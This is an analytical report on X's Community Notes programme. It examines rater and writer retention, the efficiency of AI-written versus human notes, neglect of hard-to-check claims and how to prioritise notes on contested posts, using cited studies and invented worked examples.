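Writers can also lose motivation when X publishes few of their notes. If so, they should be more likely to stop writing after an unpublished note than after a published one of similar quality. They might still keep rating.

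Effort aversion, the subject of *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), differs from tiring or leaving because a rater can avoid hard-to-check claims from their first day.

The average number of ratings per person can't separate these possibilities. In this invented example, some people rate regularly and others only occasionally.

| Month | Regular raters | Occasional raters | Total ratings | Average per person |
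|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 people, 50 ratings each | 100 people, 10 each | 6,000 | 30 |
| 200 occasional raters join | 100 people, 50 each | 300 people, 10 each | 8,000 | 20 |
| Regulars tire and half the occasional raters leave | 100 people, 40 each | 50 people, 10 each | 4,500 | 30 |

The average falls by a third when new people join, even though nobody has tired, and it stays the same when the regulars do tire because enough occasional raters have left to offset the decline.

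*Auditing the Auditors* deals with a similar problem in studying how raters responded to the rating impact rules X announced in September 2022. It separates people who were active before 1 October 2022 from those who became active in the next three months, so newcomers can't explain any change in how the earlier group rated. Researchers could split raters the same way at 2 September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writer, and check whether people who were already rating began to rate less.

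### How many people rate, and how much

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, counted about 184 million ratings by roughly 1.3 million people between January 2021 and 2 December 2025, or about 140 per person. The 1.3 million includes everyone who has ever rated a note, including anyone who has since stopped, so it can't show how many people have left or how many rated in any particular month.

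The total implies that raters added about 51 million ratings in the five months after the June 2025 count of 133.0 million, or roughly 320,000 a day. In the following months, up to mid-June 2026, the date of Andreou and Sirivianos' data, they added only about 29 million, or 150,000 a day.

Some of the difference comes from how Andreou and Sirivianos prepared their data. They set aside a further 2% of ratings for testing and removed notes with fewer than five ratings and people with fewer than ten. The removed notes and people account for at most about 5 million ratings, because each had so few. Adding all these ratings back gives at most about 200,000 a day for the later period, which is still more than a third below the rate for the earlier period.

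This might be a real decline, but the counts may not be comparable. The R Street Institute's data gives 165,000 ratings a day, which fits the later period but is hard to reconcile with 320,000 a day in the autumn. A monthly count from a single copy of the data would show whether the decline is real.

Even a real decline could have causes other than fatigue. The Community Writer filters its drafts and deletes notes that start badly, so raters may have had fewer poor notes to turn down. People could also have been using X less. To tell whether fatigue was the cause, researchers would need to know whether the same people were seeing as many notes as before and rating fewer of them.

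### What X would lose if its busiest raters left

Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters had given about 80% of all ratings. That is an average of around 570 ratings for each person in the busiest fifth and 35 for everyone else. The programme would have had about 4% fewer ratings without 13,000 people from the busiest fifth, but only 0.25% fewer without 13,000 of the others. The number of raters who leave is therefore a poor guide to lost capacity without knowing how much they used to rate.

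The concentration of ratings among raters has hardly changed in recent years. The Gini index of ratings rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and 0.81 in 2023, then stood at 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. (Andreou and Sirivianos's lower figure of 0.718 leaves out people with fewer than ten ratings, so it doesn't show that rating has become more even.) If many of the busiest raters had burned out without being replaced, the index would probably have fallen. But it would also stay level if a new set of heavy raters replaced the old one every year. And the data end only three months after AI writers arrived.

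Nudo and colleagues also simulated losing some of the most active raters by removing their ratings and rerunning X's published scoring code. Leaving out even a small fraction of this group substantially changed which notes qualified for publication, and the outcome for a note often depended on a few dozen people.

The simulation keeps everyone else's ratings the same when a regular rater leaves. In practice, X could alert someone else, or other people might come across the note and rate it. The simulation therefore probably overestimates the lasting effect of a departure, although replacements may arrive too late for a post that circulates for only a few hours.

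Departures could also affect some subjects more than others. The busiest raters are more politically polarized than raters in general, and they keep returning to notes on posts by the same accounts. Nudo and colleagues found that raters concentrated on particular accounts much more than they did in a version of the data with the posts' authors shuffled at random. If a few people who regularly rate notes on one politician's posts stopped rating, those notes might run short of ratings even though the total number of ratings barely changed.

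### Fewer new writers stay

The data on departures are better for writers than for raters. According to Indicator, 63% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Of the earlier group, 29% were still active after two years.

A measure over a shorter period shows the same trend. Of the people who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. In a typical month of 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note, and that number mostly declined during 2025.

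AI writers can't have caused these declines, because the follow-up period for even the latest of these newcomers ended before X admitted any AI writers. The total number of notes written by humans also held steady in the months after X admitted them, though fewer people could have been writing more notes each.

The decline may partly reflect who was joining. X was still opening the programme to new countries in 2023, and the people who signed up as soon as they could may have been keener than those who came later. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) point out in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, the preprint behind Indicator's report, that X can no longer make up for departures by expanding, because users everywhere are now eligible. They also cite Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that engagement with Community Notes fell after X introduced Grok. Someone who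 can ask a chatbot whether a post is true may see less reason to write a note about it.

### First notes just above and below the threshold

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues wanted to know whether getting a first note published makes people more likely to write another. Simply comparing successful and unsuccessful newcomers would be misleading, because people who write better notes may also be more committed.

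They therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff. A first note that scores 0.42 is probably not much better than one that scores 0.38, but X publishes only notes that score about 0.40 or higher. If people who wrote the higher-scoring notes are noticeably more likely to write again, publication is the likely reason. They fitted one line to the results below the threshold and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 0.40.

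A note's score changes as ratings arrive, so its final score doesn't always show whether X ever published it. X may have published a note whose score later fell below the 0.40 threshold. Among first notes with final scores between 0.35 and 0.38, X had published fewer than half at some point, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues adjusted their result for this mismatch. They also left out notes within 0.01 of the threshold, partly because X lets a published note keep its status if its score falls to 0.39.

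To illustrate the adjustment, suppose that authors whose notes fall just above the threshold are 5 percentage points more likely to write again than those whose notes fall just below it, and that notes just above it are 50 points more likely to have been published at some time. Being above the threshold then changes whether X published the note in only half of cases, so those cases must account for the whole 5-point difference. The effect of publication is therefore 5 ÷ 0.50, or 10 percentage points.

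The actual results are close to this example. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of writing again by 5.0 percentage points before the adjustment. After the adjustment, publication raised it by 9.6 points, from about 69% to 79%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. A simpler version of the analysis gave a rise of 3.3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

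These figures come from a revised version of the preprint, which calls the effect "unclear" and doesn't support the confidence of Indicator's report on the original version. Indicator wrote that publication raised the likelihood of another note by 5%, without specifying whether it meant percentage points, and took this as apparent confirmation that publication motivates writers.

Even if the 9.6-point estimate is right, lower publication rates explain very little of the 13-point fall in retention. The share of notes that X published fell by about 5 percentage points between March 2024 and May 2025. If 5 in every 100 new writers missed out on publication as a result, and each became 9.6 points less likely to write again, the share writing a second note would fall by only about half a point, or a little over one point at the top of the confidence interval.

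The calculation covers only the effect of one borderline first note. Someone whose tenth note fails may be much more discouraged, and the study doesn't measure that. The calculation also leaves out rating, though Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues acknowledge that publication may affect how much authors rate as well as write.

They also found that the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual range during a short outage in May 2025, when X stopped displaying notes. Seeing notes on X may therefore matter to contributors, although more than half the usual number continued without it. Some of those who continued may not have noticed that the notes had disappeared, and some who stopped may simply have had fewer reminders that the programme existed. Researchers could check whether ratings fell by a similar amount during the outage.

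### Why few people return to collaborative notes

De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of AI-drafted collaborative notes on 10,600 posts. The typical note had only 5 raters, and most people who rated a first version didn't return for the second.

The drop in returning raters looks like fatigue at first, but fatigue should build up as people do more work, whereas most of the loss came after a single rating. About 59 in 100 raters failed to return for the second version. The return rate then fell by about 10 points, to 30.5%, for the third version and by 9 more over the next two. (The figures for later versions cover fewer posts, and people who return once are probably more committed than those who don't, so the comparison is rough.)

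A simpler explanation is that many people never knew there was a new version. X notifies contributors when it accepts or rejects their suggested changes, but many people rate a note without suggesting any. They would have to come across the post again to see the new version, perhaps after the post had stopped circulating. Others may have seen the new version and felt they had already given their opinion.

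A single top writer can start a collaborative note, whereas the two smallest AI feeds require several requests, so some of these posts may also have interested fewer people from the start. This could explain why most of the posts had no other note. Collaborative notes had an average of 25.7 raters but a median of 5, which means a few notes attracted many raters while most attracted very few. That pattern fits differences in interest between posts better than rater fatigue, which should affect popular posts too.

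De and colleagues don't have the viewing figures to test this. They suggest other reasons for the low numbers, including dislike of collaborating with AI and the burden of suggesting changes in writing. In 4.8% of the 10,458 suggestions they classified, people openly resisted the use of AI in Community Notes. Those people had taken part, so the figure doesn't show how many others stayed away for the same reason.

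The people who took part in collaborative notes were unusually experienced. They had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes over the same period, and 83.3% had already earned the ability to write notes. Collaborative notes therefore seem to add to the work of already active contributors.

There is little sign that heavy use made contributors careless. When X incorporated suggestions from people with above-average activity on collaborative notes, the next version's helpfulness score rose by 0.037 more than it otherwise would have. That is a small gain against a publication threshold of 0.40, and the analysis covers only 285 revisions. It also can't include anyone who quit from fatigue. A better test would compare the same person's suggestions or ratings before and after a busy period.

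X could test these explanations by sending a reminder to a random half of the people who rated an earlier version. If most of them then rated the revision, the problem was that people hadn't known about it. If they opened the reminder but didn't rate, X could ask whether they had lost interest in the post or were tired of rating. Repeating the test with people who had given many ratings that week and people who had given few would help to separate the last two explanations.

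### Whether seeing notes published keeps raters interested

AI writers might also make volunteers more willing to continue. Miller and colleagues suggest that contributors find it satisfying when X publishes a note they rated, because it shows them that they used their time well. They argue that this could improve retention and engagement, but they don't test it.

People who rated the Community Writer's notes saw the notes they rated published more often than people who rated notes by top writers. In June 2026, 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that X published, compared with 17% of ratings on top writers' notes.

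Whether people find that rewarding depends partly on how they rated the note. Someone who marked a note not helpful and then saw X publish it may well feel ignored. Raters may also care less about whether a note succeeds if a machine wrote it. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that Community Notes power users appreciate AI writers and have asked for features to support them. But these power users are people who have stayed, and Coleman has an interest in the programme's success.

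The method that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues applied to writers could also test the idea on raters. Researchers could take people whose first helpful rating went to a note near the 0.40 threshold, then check how many rated again in the following month. If those whose note finished just above the threshold returned more often than those whose note finished just below it, publication probably encouraged them. X's public data include who rated each note and when, so researchers wouldn't need X's cooperation. They would have to adjust for the threshold not being sharp, and some raters may never have found out whether the note was published.

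### Recognition, privileges and pay

What would help depends on why people are rating less. Those who feel unappreciated may respond to thanks, while those who are tired may need fewer alerts. Rewarding tired raters for each rating could briefly increase their output but make them more likely to quit.

X could easily test whether recognition leads contributors to rate more. It could tell a random group how many people had seen a note they helped to publish, then compare their later rating activity with that of a group that got no message. Congratulating people only on published notes might encourage them to mark more notes helpful, so messages could also thank them for catching a bad note. Public rankings by number of ratings would be riskier, since they would give the most attention to people who are already the busiest and most polarized.

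New contributors to X's notes program must rate well before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to start rating and to take some care. The privilege of writing motivates them less once they have earned it, as most of the people who rated collaborative notes already had. It also turns some raters into writers, whose notes then need ratings. X could instead offer experienced raters privileges that help with rating, such as a choice of subjects or early access to tools for checking sources.

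Deciding what counts as good rating is harder. A reward for matching a note's final status is easy to automate, but it can favour people who guess what others will think. Andreou and Sirivianos describe work by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that rewarding consensus pushes raters in the minority towards the majority view, and who propose judging raters by demonstrated reliability instead. If raters on one side start to imitate the other, the bridging algorithm may find agreement that doesn't exist.

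Matching can also reward people who don't read the notes. In the R Street Institute's data, anyone who marked every decided AI note helpful would have matched the outcome almost nine times out of ten.

Pay would make this temptation stronger. R Street values rater time at $15 an hour, or 37.5 cents for a rating that takes 1.5 minutes. Paying that for 225,000 ratings a day would cost X about $31 million a year. Someone who clicked through a rating every 15 seconds would earn $90 an hour instead of $15. Pay could also attract people with no interest in the subject, or operators of fake accounts, and volunteers who rate as a public service might resent the change.

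X could reduce these risks by paying for a limited number of ratings on notes it selects, and by mixing in notes altered to contain a known fault, such as a source that contradicts the text. Payment would depend on finding the fault, so raters would gain nothing by guessing the majority view. The altered notes would take up some of the raters' attention, and X would have to keep them out of public scoring. A small trial could compare paid and unpaid raters on the same notes, then follow both groups after the payments stopped. If the paid group then rated less than it had before the trial, pay would have increased output but weakened the volunteers' own motivation.

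## Whether raters' effort is well spent

Recruiting or paying more raters makes sense only if their ratings achieve something. A simple measure is yield, the total number of ratings volunteers give divided by the number of notes X publishes. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes received 1,724,015 ratings and X published 5,673 of those notes, or 304 ratings per published note. Human notes received 31,895,441 ratings and X published 35,118 of those notes, or 908 ratings per published note.

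The threefold gap is the product of two differences. Human notes received about 1.5 times as many ratings as AI notes on average (81 compared with 55), and AI notes were about twice as likely to succeed.

Miller and colleagues report an even larger gap for the Community Writer in June 2026, when its notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of published notes. Other writers used about 3.8 times as many ratings per published note (78/48 divided by 22/52). The Community Writer's advantage came mostly from its notes receiving fewer ratings each, and less from their higher publication rate.

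Many ratings can go to the same published note, so R Street is wrong to infer that raters were about three times as likely to help get a correction published when they rated an AI note. In an invented example, two writers each submit ten notes, and every unpublished note gets 20 ratings.

| | Published notes | Ratings on published notes | All ratings | Ratings per published note | Share of ratings on published notes |
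|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer P | 1 | 300 | 480 | 480 | 63% |
| Writer Q | 2 | 80 | 240 | 120 | 33% |

Writer Q gets four times as many published notes as writer P from the same number of ratings, but a rating on one of P's notes is nearly twice as likely to go to a note that X publishes.

Miller and colleagues measured this likelihood directly and found it was 29% for the Community Writer's notes and 17% for top writers' notes, a ratio of 1.7. X prioritizes top writers' notes in its rating alerts, which may add ratings to their unsuccessful notes as well as their successful ones.

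### How fair the comparison is

AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write a note on any post. Li and Bakker's field study partly controls for this difference by comparing their AI writer's notes with human notes on the same set of posts. The AI notes averaged 59.5 ratings and X published 13.07% of them, while the human notes averaged 109.9 ratings and X published 18.02%. Dividing the average ratings by the publication rate gives about 455 ratings per published AI note and 610 per published human note.

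On these posts, human notes received about a third more ratings per success than AI notes, rather than three times as many. (The averages imply a total more than twice the 108,169 ratings that Li and Bakker analysed individually, so the ratio is more reliable than the totals.) AI notes received fewer ratings mainly because they arrived later, and X published a smaller share of them, so the remaining gap is not clear evidence that they were better.

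R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which people can write but AI writers can't. According to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), X leaves these notes undecided even if their helpfulness scores are high, so they could never have succeeded. They made up 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data. If they attracted ratings at the average rate, leaving them out would lower the human figure from 908 to about 748. Ratings on these notes may still be useful, since an argument that a post needs no correction can help raters judge the other notes beneath it.

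People also keep rating a note after X publishes it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024, before AI writers existed. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared publicly. Those extra ratings could affect whether the note stayed up, but they weren't part of the effort needed to publish it.

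They did often affect whether it stayed up. Of the 43,782 notes that X published, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their published status. The programme's yield therefore depends on which notes count as successes:

| What counts as a success | Successful notes | Ratings per success | Share of all ratings on successful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X published the note at some point | 43,782 | 801 | 23% |
| The note kept its published status | 30,580 | 1,147 | 15% |

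R Street counted notes by their status when it downloaded the data, so a note that appeared for a day and then came down counted as a failure, even though many readers may have seen it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), the median note that lost its published status did so 15.5 hours after publication. Posts with such notes received 65.9% of their views while a published note was attached.

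Ratings that make a public note disappear may correct a mistake. Chuai and colleagues think notes disappear more often because of polarized rating, since people who usually disagreed with a note's author became more negative once the note was public. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those people's ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose most. But removing a group that tends to object would raise a note's score whether or not the objections were justified, so the test doesn't show how many of these notes deserved to stay public.

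A better measure of yield would count only the ratings a note received before X first published it. X's public data include the time of each rating and of each note's first decision, so researchers could calculate this for AI and human notes on the same posts. They would also have to include ratings on notes that writers later deleted. If those ratings are missing from the public files, a writer that deletes its unsuccessful notes will look more efficient than it is.

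The Community Writer's notes made up 52% of published notes but received 55% of all views of published notes, so on average they were seen slightly more than other writers' notes. This counts against another possible explanation for its high yield, that it chose posts that need few ratings because few people see them. Per rating, it produced about 4.3 times as many note views as everyone else. Miller and colleagues attribute its share of views to speed, since an earlier note appears while more people are still reading the post.

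### What counts as a wasted rating

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they aren't needed. In R Street's data, raters attached the tag "note not needed" to 277,282 ratings of AI notes, 16% of the total. At R Street's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating and $15 an hour, those ratings took about 6,900 hours, worth $103,500, all of which R Street counts as waste.

The number of hours depends heavily on the assumed time per rating. At 15 seconds each, it would be about 1,150. These ratings may take less time than most, because a rater can often see that a post needs no correction without opening the note's sources.

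It is also doubtful that all this time went to notes the community considered unnecessary. R Street estimates that people spent 1,016 hours on rejected AI notes, equivalent to about 40,600 ratings. Even if all those ratings had carried the tag, at least 85% of tagged ratings would have been on notes that raters as a group did not reject. Some of those notes were probably published. R Street calls time spent on published notes a "productive investment", so it would count a tagged rating on a published note as both an investment and a waste.

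Ratings on rejected notes also explain little of the difference in ratings per published note between AI and human notes, although R Street names them as one of the two reasons for it. They made up 2.4% of ratings on AI notes and 3.4% of ratings on human notes. Without them, ratings per published note would fall from 304 to 297 for AI notes and from 908 to 877 for human notes, so the gap would still be about threefold.

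A rating that stops a bad note is useful. In one of R Street's examples, an AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character in its note but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke. Publishing the note would have put a pedantic correction under a harmless post, and readers who see many such notes may start to ignore the useful ones. X's rating impact score, as *Auditing the Auditors* describes it, also rewards raters whose ratings match a decision to reject a note.

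The benefit of marking a note not helpful depends on how other people rated it. An unrated note stays hidden anyway, so marking down a note that nobody supports changes nothing for readers. The rating matters much more when others like the note. Note A, which ten people from both sides found helpful, scored 0.79. If ten more people, five from each side, had marked it not helpful, it would have had the same ratings as note C and a score of 0.30, too low for publication.

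Rejections also lower an AI writer's daily limit and indicate what it should avoid. A few ratings of the joke note could therefore prevent many similar notes, if the operator takes them into account.

After a certain point, more ratings add very little. The 718 rejected AI notes in R Street's data had an average of about 57 ratings each, although 5 can be enough for a rejection. If 10 had been enough for each note, about 33,500 ratings would have been unnecessary. The programme would have lost something from these extra ratings only if the raters would otherwise have rated another note. Someone who marks a joke note unhelpful when they would otherwise have kept scrolling gives up some of their own time, but doesn't take a rating away from another note.

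R Street estimates the benefit from AI writers at $577,000 to $3.4 million, based on what a professional would charge for 20 minutes to two hours per note. That range matches the cost of writing all 31,464 AI notes, including the 82% that X had not published. Counting only the 5,673 published notes reduces it to about $104,000 to $625,000. R Street values all the time spent rating AI notes at $646,500, which is more than the top of the reduced range.

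The savings in writing costs are therefore not enough to show that raters' time was well spent. That also depends on which claims the published notes correct. AI notes didn't necessarily do more harm than good, though. A correction read by a million people may be worth far more than the wages of the person who could have written it, and X doesn't pay its raters.

### Claims that are hard to check

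Wack, Warren and Alam, in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, examined whether volunteers neglect claims that take effort to check. They collected 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They recruited 382 Americans through Prolific, an online survey service, and showed each person a random set of posts without notes. Two people rated each post from 1 to 5 for how believable it was and how difficult it would be to fact-check.

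X had published a note on 9.3% of the posts that participants considered easiest to check and 5.0% of those they considered hardest. The difference remained after Wack and colleagues accounted for likes, reposts and the author's followers. Each additional point of difficulty lowered the odds of a published note by about 19% (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%).

Participants also found the harder claims more believable. X had published notes on 10.5% of the claims that were easy to check but only 4.6% of those that were hard to check and plausible. If this pattern holds generally, raters put the least effort into the false claims most likely to mislead people.

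Writers proposed about as many notes on posts with hard claims as on posts with easy ones, so the gap arose after the notes were written. The paper attributes it to raters moving on when they saw that a note would take work to evaluate.

### Whether raters stayed away or disagreed

To separate disengagement from disagreement, Wack and colleagues looked at the note on each post with the most helpful ratings.

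| Ratings on that note | Average | Change for each point of difficulty | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1 | −6.5 | −9% |
| Helpful | 37.0 | −5.1 | −14% |
| Not helpful | 30.4 | −1.3 (not statistically significant) | −4% |

They argue that if raters had disagreed with the notes, the number of "not helpful" ratings should have risen. It didn't, which is good evidence against a large rise in opposition. But if people had simply stayed away, helpful and unhelpful ratings should have fallen by similar proportions. Instead, helpful ratings fell about three times as fast. In a second analysis, better suited to counts, the gap was smaller, with helpful ratings down 9% and unhelpful ratings down 4%. The results therefore suggest that fewer people rated the notes on hard claims and that those who did may have liked them slightly less.

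Raters may have had good reason to like notes on harder claims less. These notes had fewer links to sources, and raters more often said the notes missed key points. Wack and colleagues consider these differences small compared with the drop in ratings. They also point out that hard claims are harder to write about, so this difficulty can both weaken a note and discourage people from rating it.

Some of the missing ratings could be a result of notes going unpublished rather than the cause. A published note attracts more ratings, and X published more notes on easy claims. In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes that X had published at some point averaged 183 ratings, while all others averaged 69. Even if publication caused that entire difference, it would explain only about 1.5 to 2 of the 6.5 ratings lost with each point of difficulty. However, these older data cover all subjects, so they may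 be a poor guide to vaccine posts.

The measure of difficulty is also weak. Two people who rated the same post barely agreed, with a reliability score of 0.075 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Wack and colleagues point out that random disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller, so the true gap may be larger than the one they found. As a check, they had a language model investigate every post. It took an average of 77 seconds on the hardest third and 66 on the easiest third, which suggests that participants' answers were related to the work involved.

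But participants may also have called a claim hard to check because they believed it. Raters who believe a claim have a reason besides laziness to leave its correction alone. The study accounts for how believable participants found each post, but the raters on X were different people, with more experience and perhaps stronger opinions about vaccines. Some of the claims may also have been true. The language model classified 16.9% of the posts as true, though it was not significantly more likely to do so for the harder ones.

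The proposed explanation is that difficulty reduces ratings and fewer ratings prevent publication, but the evidence for the first step falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Only 155 of the posts had a published note, which limits finer comparisons. The evidence that hard claims get fewer published notes is fairly strong, but the evidence that raters' unwillingness to make an effort is the reason is weaker.

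Data on how many raters saw each note would settle much of this. If equal numbers saw notes on easy and hard claims but fewer rated the notes on hard claims, raters skipped those notes. X could also show the same people a random selection of both kinds and record how many opened the sources and how many gave up.

Wack and colleagues suggest giving contributors more credit for rating difficult notes, reminding experienced raters about notes that have stalled, and sending plausible claims with few ratings to professional fact-checkers. Extra credit would require a reliable measure of difficulty, and asking two members of the public is clearly not enough to provide one. Reminders wouldn't need such a measure, because X could send them whenever a widely read post has a note with few ratings. But they would do little for notes that have plenty of ratings and no agreement.

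### Contested claims

A post can be easy to check and still have no chance of a published note. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

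County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor appointed under President Trump publicly called the claim false. DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with a combined 25 million or so views. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the rumour, but X published none of the 60. An outside tool that separates notes with few ratings from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as lacking consensus, so more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

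DiResta chose this case because the system had failed, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it is consistent with a larger study. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. They conclude that an algorithm which requires agreement across political divides will, by design, publish too few notes on the most divisive subjects. Their data predate AI writers, so AI writers did not create the problem.

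AI writers could make it worse, however. X's daily limits and the Community Writer's post-selection model both favour subjects on which raters readily agree.

R Street's figures give an idea of the incentive. X published 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment and 15.8% of those on politics. Suppose that raters rejected 2.3% of the notes on each subject, the average for AI notes, and that X counted every note. A bot that covered only entertainment would then have a hit rate of 19.9% and could submit 494 notes a day, compared with 13.5% and 155 notes for a bot that covered only politics.

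At least one operator has already responded to this pressure. The researcher who reviews her election bot's notes by hand has had it write about health as well, because it needed more successes. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but those saying that COVID vaccines are safe met strong disapproval.

But X published a much larger share of AI notes on politics than of human notes on politics (5.7%), and a larger share even than of human notes on entertainment (11.2%). On war and conflict, it published 13.2% of AI notes and 7.1% of human notes. If X directed raters to the notes most likely to be published, AI notes on politics would therefore rank above most human notes on any subject, so this way of selecting notes need not remove politics from the programme.

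It may still change which political posts get notes. R Street sorted notes by keyword, so its political category would include both a misdated photograph of a senator and an accusation of election fraud. If AI writers mostly choose posts like the photograph, they can have a high success rate on politics without doing better on accusations of fraud. In the Los Angeles case, AI accounts wrote 13 of the notes on their own, and those failed along with the rest.

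Li and Bakker's study offers some evidence that careful wording helps on contested subjects too. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored 0.104 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was especially clear on health and conspiracy theories. But it shrank towards the extremes, and faster on the right. The study's fitted formula gives an advantage of about 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 on the viewpoint line and about 0.01 at +0.5. Better notes can win over some sceptical raters, but the algorithm needs approval from raters on the right, where AI notes gained least.

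### Ranking notes by public value

A note's chance of publication matters, because a note that X never publishes doesn't help readers, but it is a mistake to rank notes by that chance alone. R Street recommends that operators also consider how widely a post is spreading and how much harm it could do before they write a note. One way to combine these factors is to multiply the chance of publication by reach (the number of views still to come) and by the harm each uncorrected view might do. The posts and numbers below are invented, and harm is scored from 1 to 10.

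| Post | Chance of publication | Views still to come | Harm per view | Chance × reach × harm | Ratings used | Value per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old celebrity photograph presented as new | 30% | 200,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 20 | 3,000 |
| False advice on the dose of a medicine | 8% | 500,000 | 8 | 320,000 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Election rumour that divides raters | 1% | 5,000,000 | 5 | 250,000 | 400 | 625 |

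Ranked only by their chance of being published, the note on the celebrity photograph comes first and the one on the election rumour last. Adding reach and harm to the ranking puts the medical advice first and the photograph last. If raters' time is the scarce resource, X should also consider how many ratings each note would use. That keeps the medical advice first but moves the photograph back above the election rumour, because the photograph needs so few ratings.

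X already considers expected popularity in its rating prompts and user demand in the feeds it gives AI writers. But the formula for daily limits counts a published note the same whether a thousand people or ten million read it, and Miller and colleagues describe no step in the Community Writer that scores posts for harm.

Reach is the easiest of the three to estimate, as long as X counts only the views a post gets after the note would appear. Wack and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours of a post cut reposts by about half, while notes attached after 47 hours had almost no effect. Even on a very popular post, a note may therefore have little effect by the time raters agree on it.

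Small errors in the estimated chance of publication can also change the ranking. If the election note's chance were 2% instead of 1%, its combined score would double to 500,000 and it would come first. At 0.1%, its score would be 25,000 and it would come last. A model that predicts publication fairly well overall may still fail to distinguish 2% from 0.1%.

Harm is the hardest part, because people disagree about it for the same political reasons they disagree about notes. If X's staff decided that election rumours were worth five points and vaccine rumours eight, they would gain influence that the programme's founders meant to leave to contributors. Using requests from users instead would not be neutral either. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that people request notes disproportionately on posts by Democrats, while contributors more often write them on posts by Republicans. X could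 instead ask a politically mixed sample of contributors to rate the harm of broad types of claim, such as false medical advice, and apply the results to every post of that type. This would take far fewer ratings than judging each post separately.

X could also change the incentive without measuring harm. When calculating a writer's hit rate, it could give published notes more weight if more people saw them, and leave out notes that failed only because raters split along political lines. Operators could then cover an election without losing most of their daily limit. But they would also have a reason to submit notes on every popular political post, even notes with no hope of being published, and these would take up raters' time. X would need to limit how many of each writer's notes it left out.

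For a rumour like the one in Los Angeles, the best use of raters is probably a short test. X could choose one or two of the clearest of the 51 notes making the same correction, show them to perhaps 40 people from both sides, and stop collecting ratings if they were deadlocked. That would give a widely read correction a fair chance without using hundreds of ratings to confirm an already obvious disagreement.
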